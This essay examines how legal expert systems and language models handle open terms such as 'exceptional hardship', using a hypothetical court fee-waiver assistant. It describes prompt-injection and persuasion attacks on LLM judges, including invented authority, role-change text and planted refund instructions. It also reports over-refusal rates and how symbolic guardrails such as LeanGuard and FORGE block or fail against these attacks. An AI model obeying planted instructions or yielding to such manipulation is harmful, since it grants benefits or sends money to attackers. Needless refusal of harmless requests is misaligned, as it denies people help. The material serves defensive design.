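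Popple tested SHYSTER in four areas of Australian law, including the meaning of "authorisation" in copyright, which the statute leaves undefined. Given the facts of a dispute over Amstrad's tape recorders, SHYSTER reached the same conclusion as the House of Lords, that the company had not authorised its customers to copy music. One matching result is weak evidence, but it shows that a program can produce a sensible answer about an open term. In 2003, researchers joined SHYSTER to a rule-based system, using rules for the statute and past cases for the open terms. The court could treat "exceptional hardship" in the same way.

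Comparing claims with past cases would still leave open texture in the descriptions of the cases. Suppose that a program compares hardship claims on two attributes, with a weight of 3 for whether the cost was unavoidable and 1 for whether it was the applicant's own. In one past case both answers were yes and the judge granted the waiver, and in another both were no and the judge refused it. Mara's cost is her father's, so her second answer is no. If she calls the cost unavoidable, her claim differs from the granted one by 1 and from the refused one by 3, so the program predicts a waiver. If her sister had offered to pay half, and Mara therefore answers no to the first question as well, her claim matches the refused one exactly. The prediction depends on whether the cost counts as "unavoidable", which is as open to argument as "hardship" was.

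### How much open texture had to do with the failure

By 2000, according to Leith, most people in the field had dropped the name "legal expert system" in favor of "decision support". Open texture may not have been the main reason. MYCIN, a medical program that recommended antibiotics, had no statutes to interpret, yet it went unused on hospital wards despite doing well in the laboratory. Its designer, Edward Shortliffe, found that doctors ignored a tool that did not suit how they wanted to work.

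CASE, a sentencing program for magistrates' courts, supplied the rules and summaries of appeals and left the discretionary part of the decision to the magistrate. This was a reasonable way to deal with open-textured terms, but the program never got beyond the demonstration stage. Leith doubts that magistrates found the rules difficult enough to want such help.

Developers also worried about liability if they sold legal advice to the public, and the programs were hard to maintain. Sergot and colleagues found that once they had hundreds of rules, even a minor change could force them to restructure the program, and whether it did was "largely a matter of luck". Their program covered a single Act that courts had not yet begun to interpret. A commercial product would have needed the same work after every amendment and important judgment.

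Leith also blames the easy availability of research money. Britain's Alvey Programme put about £200 million of public funds into computing research in the 1980s, and he thinks academics promised whatever would attract a share of it. Legal systems were a small part of the programme. Leith quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that logic programming had not fulfilled some of its most ambitious promises. But Kowalski was explaining why programmers had not replaced their usual languages with Prolog, which has little to do with open-textured terms such as "hardship" or "good character".

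Most of this history comes from Leith, who spent years arguing that the field was a mistake, so it probably overstates the failure. Even the nationality program is not clearly a failure. Its designers never meant to develop it into a working service, and *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes it as a proof of concept.

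Some systems that researchers found too simple to be interesting were also in use. In *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, Bench-Capon noted that researchers insisted on elaborate models of legal reasoning, while commercial developers were building systems with very basic logic and claiming that they worked. France's income tax program was in use too. Leith would not count such programs as expert systems. He calls the yes-or-no questions on a British health advice website a decision tree, and at best a distant relative of an expert system.

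Legal expert systems failed as replacements for a lawyer's judgement, and open texture is a good part of the reason. Programs that apply amounts, dates and categories stayed in use in tax and benefits offices, where officials had already settled most questions of meaning and staff could deal with the rest.

### What each way of handling an open term offers a manipulator

Designers in the 1980s usually built these systems for professionals, such as magistrates or lawyers. Susskind argued that lawyers could be trusted to respect a system's limits. A public assistant takes its answers from the applicant, who wants a particular result, so a method that was safe with professional users may not be safe for the court. The court has three basic options when its program reaches the term "exceptional hardship".

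It can ask the user. The program might put the legal question directly to Mara, as the nationality program did with the right of abode, and record her yes. Any applicant can do the same, and once *H* is true the formula simplifies:

$$W \leftrightarrow R \land \big((I < 1500 \land S < 3000) \lor \text{true}\big) \quad \text{becomes} \quad W \leftrightarrow R$$

Every resident who answers yes when asked whether her hardship is exceptional gets a waiver, so the limits on income and savings no longer matter. An applicant can get the waiver without misleading a language model or even lying, because she may sincerely think her hardship is exceptional. If the program only gives advice, a conditional answer such as "you qualify if your hardship is exceptional" avoids the problem. If the program also grants waivers, the condition protects the court only if somebody checks it before the waiver takes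 effect.

The court can instead fix a definition, for example that hardship is exceptional when care costs exceed 40 per cent of monthly income. Mara then needs bills of more than 560 a month, and no argument will help her if they come to 550. But this is no longer the rule in the law. An applicant who earns 1,600 and has just lost her home in a fire gets no waiver, while one who earns 9,000 and pays 3,700 for care gets one, although she has 5,300 left. Applicants also know exactly what to aim for, and someone whose bills come to 550 might ask the nursing home to add another service.

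A legislature could openly make the 40 per cent rule law, but a programmer who adopts it to finish the code is changing the law without authority. English courts let public bodies follow a policy when they exercise a discretion, but require them to listen to people who have a reason to depart from it. COHUBICOL similarly criticises some rules-as-code projects for treating law as nothing but rules and leaving no room for people to contest what the rules should mean.

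The remaining option is to refer the case to a person. The program needs to do this only when the answer on hardship could change the outcome, as it could for Mara. This serves the same purpose as Gardner's sorting for the one term that the court has marked as open. What an applicant writes about her hardship cannot prevent the referral, because the program never reads it.

Referral takes a lot of staff time. If 300 applications a month depend on hardship and each takes a clerk 20 minutes, the court needs 100 hours a month. Lists like Schild's could reduce this. If they settled 180 of the applications, the other 120 would take 40 hours. But the lists would also bring back some weaknesses of the other methods, since an applicant could falsely claim to have lost her home in a fire, and the court would have to check.

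Mara can also persuade a clerk, but she is entitled to try because the hardship clause exists to let people explain their circumstances. The clerk can ask for the nursing home's invoices, and a judge can review the decision. The time lost to hopeless claims is harder to avoid. Anyone over the limits loses nothing by claiming hardship, and each claim takes 20 minutes that could go to applicants with a real need.

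Hart's point about penumbras also applies to conditions that look settled. A student who spends half the year abroad may not know whether she is "resident", and if the program accepts only yes or no, it again lets the interested party decide. The court could add a "not sure" button that sends the question to staff, but an applicant who expects to lose on residence may prefer to answer yes. If staff receive enough of these referrals, the court will be tempted to let a language model judge the open terms instead, which would save the clerk's time but again allow applicants to influence the decision through persuasion.

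## Language models that turn a user's story into legal facts

If the court lets a model judge hardship, the model reads what the applicant wrote and supplies one value, *H*. The engine still applies the rest of the fee rule. The design's safety then depends on how often *H* is wrong and how easily an applicant can make it wrong.

### From a sentence to a value

Suppose Mara writes that her father went into a nursing home in May and that she pays 700 a month towards it. The model first finds the words that are relevant to a fact in the rules. It then forms a candidate fact, such as "the applicant pays 700 a month for a parent's care", and returns yes, no or a probability for whether that fact is true. The engine puts this value into the formula and calculates the result.

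The model can copy the figure of 700 from Mara's sentence, but "exceptional hardship" does not appear there, so the model has to make a legal judgement based on the figure and the rest of her circumstances. The engine receives both as plain values, with nothing to show that one was copied and the other is an opinion.

Nor can it correct a wrong one. For a resident whose income or savings are over the limit, the formula shrinks to a single term:

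$$W \leftrightarrow \text{true} \land (\text{false} \lor H) \quad \text{becomes} \quad W \leftrightarrow H$$

Let *g* be the chance that the model marks *H* true for such a person when the hardship is not exceptional. Every one of these errors produces a waiver, so the attack success rate equals *g*, however carefully the programmers wrote the engine. The relevant *g* is the rate on text that attackers have chosen, which may be much higher than the rate on ordinary applications.

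The court could require a verified document as well. Write *D* for "the court has confirmed the bill with the nursing home", and replace *H* in the rule with *H* ∧ *D*. If *d* is the chance that *D* is true in a case where the model has wrongly accepted the hardship, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = g \times d$$

With *g* at 8 per cent and *d* at 5 per cent, the rate falls to 0.4 per cent, or one attempt in 250. Honest applicants also have to pass both tests, so fewer of them get the waiver. If the model recognises hardship in 90 per cent of honest applicants, and 90 per cent of those people can produce a document that the court can confirm, 81 per cent of honest applicants get the waiver.

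The benefit disappears if the two checks fail together. If the same model reads the plea and the invoice, and an instruction hidden in the invoice makes it accept both, then *d* is close to 100 per cent and the attacker is back at 8 per cent. The same happens when an applicant has a genuine bill of ordinary size. *D* is then true, and the waiver depends only on the model's judgement, because a document can prove that the bill exists but not that it makes the hardship exceptional.

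### Passing on the model's doubt

A yes or no hides how close the decision was. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, pass probabilities to the rules instead. Their system guards a general chatbot, not a benefits service, but it separates grounding from rules in the same way as the court's design. For each fact in the policy, the software asks a model whether the fact is true and reads off how likely the model is to answer "True" or "False". If those likelihoods are *q*<sub>T</sub> and *q*<sub>F</sub>, the probability of the fact is

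$$\hat{p} = \frac{q_T}{q_T + q_F}$$

so 0.30 for "True" and 0.10 for "False" give 0.75. ProbLog, a version of Prolog that handles uncertain facts, then applies the policy.

In one example, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refused. The grounding model gave a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the request was harmless. Under the policy, refusing a harmless request is an error called over-refusal. ProbLog treated the two facts as independent and multiplied their probabilities to get about 0.54 for over-refusal. This was above the threshold of 0.5, so the system instructed the chatbot to answer.

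The researchers used 200 unsafe test prompts and 250 safe ones that often sounded alarming. Unsafe compliance means giving harmful help in reply to an unsafe prompt.

| Method | Unsafe compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| Model as judge | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5 | 14.4 |

PL-Guard let through 1 unsafe reply and refused 36 harmless requests, while the judging model let through 12 and refused 13. That trade-off may be good for a chatbot that could help someone build a weapon, but it is less clearly good for a court, where a wrong refusal denies somebody a hearing. The comparison also doesn't establish that separating facts from rules caused the improvement, since a stricter judging model might have reached a similar balance. Increasing the number of facts in the policy from 4 to 16 cut unsafe compliance from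 2.0 to 0.5 per cent, but increasing it to 24 made no further difference.

Nobody attacked PL-Guard, and its one unsafe reply shows where an attack would go. A user had asked for another person's official record. The grounding model put the chance that the request was harmful at 0.060 and the chance that the reply gave harmful instructions at 0.107. ProbLog multiplied these, got 0.006 and let the reply stand. Chatterji and colleagues point out that the logic was sound and the facts were wrong. (They also doubt the benchmark's label, because the reply only sent the user to the proper government office.)

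Multiplying probabilities can lead the program to refuse an applicant who probably meets each condition. If the court split hardship into three conditions and the model gave each a probability of 75 per cent, the product would be 42 per cent, which is below the threshold. An applicant whose claim stands at 48 per cent would need only slightly warmer wording to pass. Chatterji and colleagues have not calibrated their probabilities, so facts rated 75 per cent likely won't necessarily turn out true three times in four.

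### Irrelevant details and invented authority

A good grounding model should respond to some changes in a story and ignore others. The answer may properly change if Mara's bill rises from 700 to 1,200, but it should not change if she adds that a famous lawyer agrees with her. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this distinction for Chinese criminal law and a system, LexGuard, designed to pass it.

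LexGuard encodes the criminal code as formal constraints, which a model drafted and the researchers' software checked. For each case, one model acting as a prosecutor and another acting as a defence lawyer each list facts and the provisions that might apply. A solver then tests which provisions the facts satisfy. The constraints do not include attributes such as a defendant's wealth or gender, so these cannot affect the solver directly, but they can still influence what the two models extract.

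In a worked example in the paper, two models made the same extraction errors even though their opposed roles should have helped them catch each other's mistakes. The case text describes a man accused of selling drugs who was arrested by the police and had earlier spent time in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. Both models wrongly reported that he had previous convictions and had surrendered voluntarily. The solver therefore concluded that he was a recidivist who must receive a heavier punishment, and that his surrender allowed a lighter one.

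One of LexGuard's prompts also instructs the model to choose a reasonable default when information is missing, and to lean towards leniency when judging severity. If a fee-waiver assistant used that instruction, applicants would benefit from leaving out their savings.

The attacks added text to a case without changing its facts. This text cited invented legal authority, demanded a particular verdict, tried to give the model a new role, or imitated the format of an official answer. The attacks succeeded against plain GPT-5.2 in 56.3 per cent of the cases it had previously got right, and against LexGuard built on the same model in 49.9 per cent of the cases LexGuard had previously got right.

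That difference is weak evidence. In a breakdown by type of attack and source of cases, LexGuard had been right before the attack in only 5 to 11 per cent of cases, or two to four cases in each group. All eight success rates in the breakdown are 50 per cent or higher, so they cannot average 49.9. The share of answers that stayed the same under attack, which rests on more cases, was 26.0 per cent for LexGuard and 5.7 per cent for the plain model. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since each answer is a whole list of provisions, but a system that changes about three in four answers under attack is too unreliable to be put in charge of waivers.

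When a change in the facts legally required a different answer, LexGuard adjusted its answer correctly in 83.5 per cent of cases, against 74.3 per cent for the plain model. It was weaker on facts about a person's state of mind or role, scoring 51.2 per cent for specific offences, compared with 80.9 per cent for facts about conduct, though the lower figure comes from only about 20 cases.

### Translating a case or answering it

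If translating the user's story into facts is the weak point, it may be better for the model to answer the whole question directly. Tax law allows a fair comparison of the two approaches because researchers have a set of short written cases with known answers. Han and colleagues had models translate the tax rules into code. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used rules that people had written in Prolog and had models translate only the cases. They compared this with giving the same models the statutes and asking for the answer directly.

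They then made altered versions, changing the amounts in a case by up to 30 per cent, the numbers in the statute, or both. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found the exact tax due.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, case and statute changed | Translated, original | Translated, case and statute changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 66 | 83 | 77 |
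| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 73 | 88 | 81 |
| o4-mini | 59 | 43 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 82 | 80 |

Translation did better than direct answering for every model here, and far better for the weakest. It was not always steadier, since o4-mini's score fell about as much with either method. The difference is clearer on yes-or-no questions that involve numbers, where Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99 to 75 per cent when it answered directly but stayed at 98 when it translated. Memory is probably part of the reason. Gemini 3 Pro could pick out the dataset's original wording from close paraphrases about 90 per cent of the time, after a correction for chance, so having seen the original cases before may have helped it answer them directly.

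On questions without numbers, such as whether one person counts as another's dependant, the 12 models averaged 89 per cent when they answered directly and 79 per cent when they translated. This is the more worrying result for the court, because translation helps most with income and savings, where the court hardly needs a model, and is the worse method for the kind of question that hardship most resembles. Rewording the cases made almost no difference to either average. But the rewording was neutral, so this shows that models can cope with different phrasing and is little evidence of how they would handle phrasing that someone chose in order to win.

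A system that translates a user's story into legal facts can avoid some wrong answers by declining to answer. Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarise earlier work by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, in which a program withheld its answer whenever the generated code failed a check. GPT-5 answering directly was right in 76 per cent of cases and wrong in 24 per cent. With hand-written rules and the option to withhold, it was right in 50 per cent and wrong in 2 per cent, and it would have left the other 48 per cent to a person.

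Exceptions are another reason to leave the rules to a solver. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) returns to the British Nationality Act and finds that leading models fail on chains of exceptions, which formal rules handle easily. The system must actually run the solver, though, because models often misstate what it would conclude. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and then predict the solver's result. The models often reported a definite result as if it came from the solver, when the real solver found that the clause didn't settle the matter. The rate ranged from 15.3 to 52.5 per cent across the models.

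The same study found that models added assumptions that were not in the contract. One clause limited the use of information to the purpose for which a party had disclosed it. That does not strictly imply a limit to purposes "stated in the Agreement", because the agreement may not state any. A lawyer might make this assumption without noticing, and the two human annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of examples, mostly over this sort of gap. When a model fills such a gap in an applicant's story, the engine treats the guess as an established fact.

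### A rules engine with open terms

Dutch insolvency law has provided the closest match yet to the court's problem. When a company goes bankrupt, Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act lets the person who manages the bankruptcy undo an earlier deal if it was voluntary, it harmed creditors, and the people involved knew or ought to have known that it would. For example, a director might have sold himself the company car a few months before the bankruptcy.

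For *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) encoded the statutory article in Catala by hand, with advice from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. They left its three open terms as true-or-false inputs. One language model routine extracts dates and simple facts, and three others decide the open terms after reading relevant passages from a collection of 846 Dutch judgments. The design resembles the pairing of SHYSTER with statutory rules, except that nobody has to describe each past case by hand.

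On ten cases from outside the collection, the system reached the court's verdict in six or seven, depending on the model. The researchers scored each open term with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken findings. Scores were 0.82 to 0.89 for voluntariness and 0.75 to 0.86 for harm to creditors, but only 0.10 to 0.25 for knowledge. Giving the models five or ten past judgments to read made no clear difference to these results. Ten cases is a very small sample. Most came from a law journal that picks interesting cases, so the system might do better on routine ones.

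The judgments did change the explanations. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions about harm, and Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible. An applicant reading a refusal, or a clerk reading a grant, could easily take such a citation as proof that the law required that decision.

In another case, Mistral's model placed a 2005 deal within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The Catala program compared the dates and rejected this. All three models also treated the debtor's knowledge as unproven. The program had nothing to check that against, so it returned the wrong verdict. The court had treated knowledge as established because the other side had not properly disputed it, which the models could hardly have inferred from the facts they received.

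Those facts, like LexGuard's, came from published judgments, in which a judge had already sorted the parties' stories. Researchers wrote the tax cases as neat paragraphs. A hardship plea is harder to turn into legal facts because its author wants a particular answer.

### Agreement, accuracy and persuasion

A court might at least hope to make a model apply "exceptional hardship" the same way every time. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton studied how to achieve this kind of consistency. They took 56 broadly worded rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five open-weight models whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models gave conflicting answers for more than half of the conversations.

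They measured disagreement with entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give answer *y*, the entropy is

$$-\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Five judges who agree have an entropy of 0. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72, and a three-to-two split has 0.97. Telling all the judges to use one method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly, usually lowered the entropy, although for some rules only a few of the 12 methods helped. Rewriting the rule worked better. In the rewriting experiment, a single model played 12 interpreters, each following a different method, and small edits cut the average entropy of five rules from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

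One of those edits shows how rewording a rule to increase agreement can also change its meaning. The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the new one required it only not to "promote or condone" them. A reply that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the second version and arguably fails the first. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that a rule can be interpreted consistently without matching its author's intent. Defining "exceptional hardship" by a fixed threshold of 40 per cent of income would reduce the term's entropy to zero but would still be the wrong rule.

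Agreement also doesn't measure resistance to manipulation. A model that accepts every hardship claim is perfectly consistent, and no plea can change its answer, but it gives a waiver to every resident who asks. The court would need three tests to measure the three properties separately. It could run one application many times to see whether the answer varies, compare the answers with judges' decisions, and rewrite the plea while keeping the facts fixed to see how much the wording alone changes the answer.

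Researchers have run versions of the last test on models that grade or compare other work. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording often raised the scores of flawed solutions without changing their content. Every judging model in the study was vulnerable, and combining several persuasion techniques worked better than using one.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested whether language models acting as judges keep their verdicts when challenged. The judges agreed with human preferences 67 per cent of the time when they were left alone or neutrally asked to reconsider. Agreement fell to 48 per cent when somebody claiming authority argued against whatever they had first decided. They abandoned 45 per cent of their correct decisions and 54 per cent of their wrong ones, so they barely distinguished good challenges from bad ones. Agreement fell by only about 3 points in another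 version, where the challenger did not always oppose the first verdict. The harsher version is closer to the court's situation, because applicants who have won don't argue. The judges were choosing between pieces of text, not deciding legal claims, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Whether a model should decide hardship

There is a serious case for letting a language model decide. The old expert systems failed on open terms partly because a person had to reduce every situation to attributes that a programmer had thought of beforehand. A language model can read about a fire, a nursing home or something nobody has listed, and relate it to past decisions. It would be available at any hour and in the applicant's own language. It can also respond to argument, which the hardship clause calls for. The difficulty is that compelling legal arguments should persuade such a system, but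 not so easily that it becomes impressionable, as *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, which tests models on hard legal questions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

None of these studies shows a model holding that balance. In the persuasion experiments, models changed their answers when they should not have. The Dutch system did worst on the one of its three terms that required the most judgement, even though nobody was trying to fool it. A language model can read an applicant's account, which the older systems could not, but it has not yet overcome their inability to judge. It also lets the applicant's choice of words affect the result, which did not happen with programs that ignored those words.

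It therefore makes sense to ask the model narrower questions, such as whom a bill names, how much it is for and when the payments began. Staff can check each answer against the document. A clerk then reads Mara's own words, rather than a model's summary, and decides whether the hardship is exceptional, so no plea can lead to a waiver unless a person has read it.

This still takes most of the staff time, and help from a model may not reduce it much. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. A small model suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and the officials edited them. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of 4 seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts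 had involved the model saw no overall difference in quality. Two officials who said the tool often pointed them to new topics wrote clearly better questions with it, closing a gap with their colleagues. The model was much weaker than current ones, and the officials worked without the usual backlog, so a busy court might gain more. But the earlier estimate of 100 staff hours a month should stand until the court has measured a better figure.

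## Rule checks on an assistant's actions and what they prevented

Once a clerk has read Mara's account and decided that her hardship is exceptional, someone has to record the waiver and tell her about it. If a language model does this, an applicant could try to talk it into recording a waiver that no clerk approved. In the design with guarded tools, the model can converse freely, but a symbolic guardrail, written in ordinary code, decides whether each action goes ahead.

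### How a check at the point of action works

A model acts by proposing a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as "register a waiver for case 4711". Other software intercepts the call, looks up the relevant facts in records the model cannot edit, applies the rules to them, and either runs the tool or returns a refusal. However often an applicant persuaded the model to propose Mara's waiver, the check would still find savings of 3,200 and no clerk's approval.

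Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guardrail of this kind written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. It uses permits, which say what kinds of action the assistant may take, requirements, which must all be met, and prohibitions. If the *p*s are the permits that apply to a call, the *r*s the requirements and the *f*s the prohibitions, the rule for allowing the call is

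$$\text{allow} \leftrightarrow (p_1 \lor p_2 \lor \ldots) \land (r_1 \land r_2 \land \ldots) \land (\neg f_1 \land \neg f_2 \land \ldots) \land E$$

where ¬ means "not" and *E* means that the program evaluated every part without an error.

Suppose a customer wants to return a $60 lamp. An attacker has planted a note in the order, instructing the assistant to send the refund to the attacker's gift card and claiming that the customer has already agreed. The assistant reads the note when it looks up the order and proposes that refund, but LeanGuard blocks it. The assistant then asks the customer, who confirms a refund to the card used to buy the lamp, and it proposes the refund again.

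| Condition | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A permit covers returns | Yes | Yes |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant has read the order's status | Yes | Yes |
| The order has arrived | Yes | Yes |
| The customer has confirmed this exact refund | No | Yes |
| The money goes to a payment method the rules allow | No | Yes |
| A prohibition applies | No | No |
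| Every part evaluated without an error | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Denied | Allowed |

The planted note does not affect the check, because LeanGuard never treats text from a tool as evidence. A confirmation counts once, and only for the action the customer saw, so an attacker cannot reuse it for a larger refund.

The last condition, *E*, matters when a record is missing. A shop might allow a refund only if it has not already refunded the order. If the refund database is down, a carelessly written program finds no earlier refund, treats "not already refunded" as true and pays again. LeanGuard denies the call instead.

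Sankar and colleagues proved that their program allows a call only when the written policy does, but the proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In their customer-service tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. A court could avoid these errors by having applicants press a real button.

### How much of a policy code can check

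A program can check a rule only if someone has stated it precisely. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents. In 49, the agent received no rules about security or safety. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five had checkable rules that applied across all tasks, and all five tested narrow assistants. This supports the premise that an operator can list in advance what a narrow assistant has to do, although most benchmarks for narrow assistants also had no checkable rules.

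The researchers then went through the policies of three assistants, one each for airline customers, drivers and medical records. They counted 126 actual requirements and judged that code could enforce 93 (74 per cent). All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as comparing a customer's number with the one on a ticket, rejecting a badly formed call, asking the user to confirm, or showing a fixed message.

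The share of requirements that code could enforce ranged from 17 of 18 for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical one. The medical benchmark had no policy of its own, so the researchers had language models write one. Excluding that benchmark, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86 per cent.

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce:

- **Style**, such as staying neutral in tone.
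- **Not making things up**, such as giving customers only information that came from them or from a tool.
- **Following a procedure**, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense**, such as offering compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it.

An operator can make some of these rules enforceable by changing the design or the rule. Splitting the conversation into stages would enforce the order of the questions, and a fixed question flow already does this. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but it would block a customer who asks for "some money back".

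To find out how often the checks matter, the researchers ran each assistant with and without them. The assistants had the full policy in their prompts both times.

| Assistant and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks (%) | Tasks completed without checks (%) | Tasks completed with checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20 | 68 | 70 |
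| Car, GPT-5 | 21 | 59 | 72 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23 | 59 | 67 |
| Medical records with a manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62 | Not measured | Not measured |

The medical assistant did worse when it had general-purpose tools instead of one tool for each job. With the general-purpose tools, which could send any request to the records system, it broke a rule in 39 per cent of ordinary runs and 78 per cent of runs with a manipulative user.

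With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This was certain in advance, because the same checks defined violations and blocked them. It therefore does not show that the rules covered everything that could go wrong. The useful figures are the violation rates without checks, which measure how often a model breaks a written rule that a few lines of code could have enforced.

Task success did not fall for any assistant. It rose clearly for the car and medical assistants, but the airline gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the checks helped because a blocked assistant receives an error message and can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its guardrail, FORGE, raised average task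 success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. The gains came mainly from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action.

One of the checks by Hong and colleagues is meant to ensure that customers cancel only their own tickets. The guarded tool asks for a customer number and compares it with the owner's number on the ticket. This catches a model that has confused two customers, but the model fills in the customer number itself, so an attacker who knows the owner's number could persuade the model to enter it. The number should come from the customer's login, which the model cannot change.

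### What happened under attack

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on seven domains of DTap, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted customer-service attacks far better than GPT-5.2. Some attacks came directly from the user, and others were in material the assistant read. The assistants ran on five small Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each pair of figures in the table shows the rate without LeanGuard, then with it.

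| Domain | Legitimate tasks completed (%) | Direct attacks that succeeded (%) | Indirect attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1 → 75.3 | 55.1 → 2.4 | 13.0 → 1.2 |
| Customer service | 71.1 → 29.0 | 72.4 → 7.2 | 20.9 → 10.8 |
| Travel | 66.6 → 0.0 | 64.3 → 0.0 | 19.8 → 9.7 |
| Medical | 45.9 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 14.2 | 41.2 → 2.0 |
| All seven domains | 53.1 → 12.5 | 57.9 → 5.9 | 22.3 → 3.8 |

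The attack rates fell sharply, but so did the benign success rate. The researchers had allowed the assistants to read records but not to change them. The travel assistant's zero for direct attacks is therefore not very informative, because it could not book trips for anyone. Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that an assistant completed only without LeanGuard, 992 failed because LeanGuard would not let the medical assistant register a patient. Another 810 failed because the assistant lacked the authority or approval for some other change.

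Telecom is the fairest test because its legitimate tasks rarely required any changes. There, LeanGuard stopped most attacks without hindering legitimate tasks. A court assistant that only tells people whether they seem to qualify would similarly have little need to make changes. An assistant that records waivers needs permission to make changes, and the telecom result does not show how well LeanGuard would protect it.

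In another experiment, the researchers did let the assistants make changes. It used τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark that Nakash and colleagues adapted for their attacks. Without LeanGuard, assistants carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in 1,390 conversations, and with it they carried out none. Task success went from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent when LeanGuard explained its refusals, a difference that could be chance, and fell to 68.9 per cent when it gave no explanation. The drop was concentrated in retail, where success fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent even with explanations. These conversations contained no planted instructions, and the assistants in the attack experiment could not make changes, so neither experiment tested LeanGuard under both conditions at once.

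FORGE's tests come closer to combining the two. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a general assistant handles banking, messages, travel and office work while attackers hide instructions in what it reads. FORGE records which messages and documents could have influenced each action. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One of them looks like this:

```
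Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks action *a* if *a* sends something outside the organisation, could have been influenced by untrusted text, and could contain secret information. The court could use the same rule to stop its assistant from emailing another applicant's file to a stranger after reading a hostile bank statement.

When GPT-4o was the assistant, attacks succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time against a simple defence that repeats the user's request. Adding FORGE, with rules that checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its details came from, cut this to 0.9 per cent. The assistant also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 62.5 per cent compared with 83.7 per cent. A stricter policy, which blocked any consequential action after the assistant had read untrusted text, cut attack success to 0.6 per cent and task completion to 33.2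 per cent. A court could hardly use this policy, because its assistant reads untrusted text from an applicant in every case.

A fee-waiver assistant would probably lose less than the 21 percentage points lost under the milder policy. A general assistant has to handle requests that nobody listed in advance, so its guard often cannot distinguish legitimate unusual actions from illegitimate ones, whereas the court knows every action its assistant will need to take.

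### What the guarantees depend on

Developers of symbolic guardrails often promise that certain actions cannot happen. As long as its conditions are true, this guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An attack success rate, even a very low one, describes only a particular set of attacks and may rise when attackers adapt.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE requires that every relevant action pass through the guard, that the facts given to the guard be accurate, and that the policy express what the operator intended. An attacker who can't break the logic will look for a case where one of these conditions fails.

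Facts are easiest to attack when they come from conversation. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the customer's reason for cancelling. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the published airline rules of PCAS, apparently an earlier name for FORGE, search the conversation for words on a prepared list. A customer who phrases the reason differently can get a different result. As with PL-Guard, the system may apply exact logic to incorrect facts.

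Rules that a model writes can also be wrong. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's ToolGuard, which uses language models to turn a policy document into a coded check for each tool. The best checks passed an average of 82 per cent of hand-written tests when people had matched the parts of the policy to the tools, and 75 per cent when a model did the matching too. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that lets developers add ToolGuard to their own assistants. A developer who skips the review of the generated code could deploy such errors.

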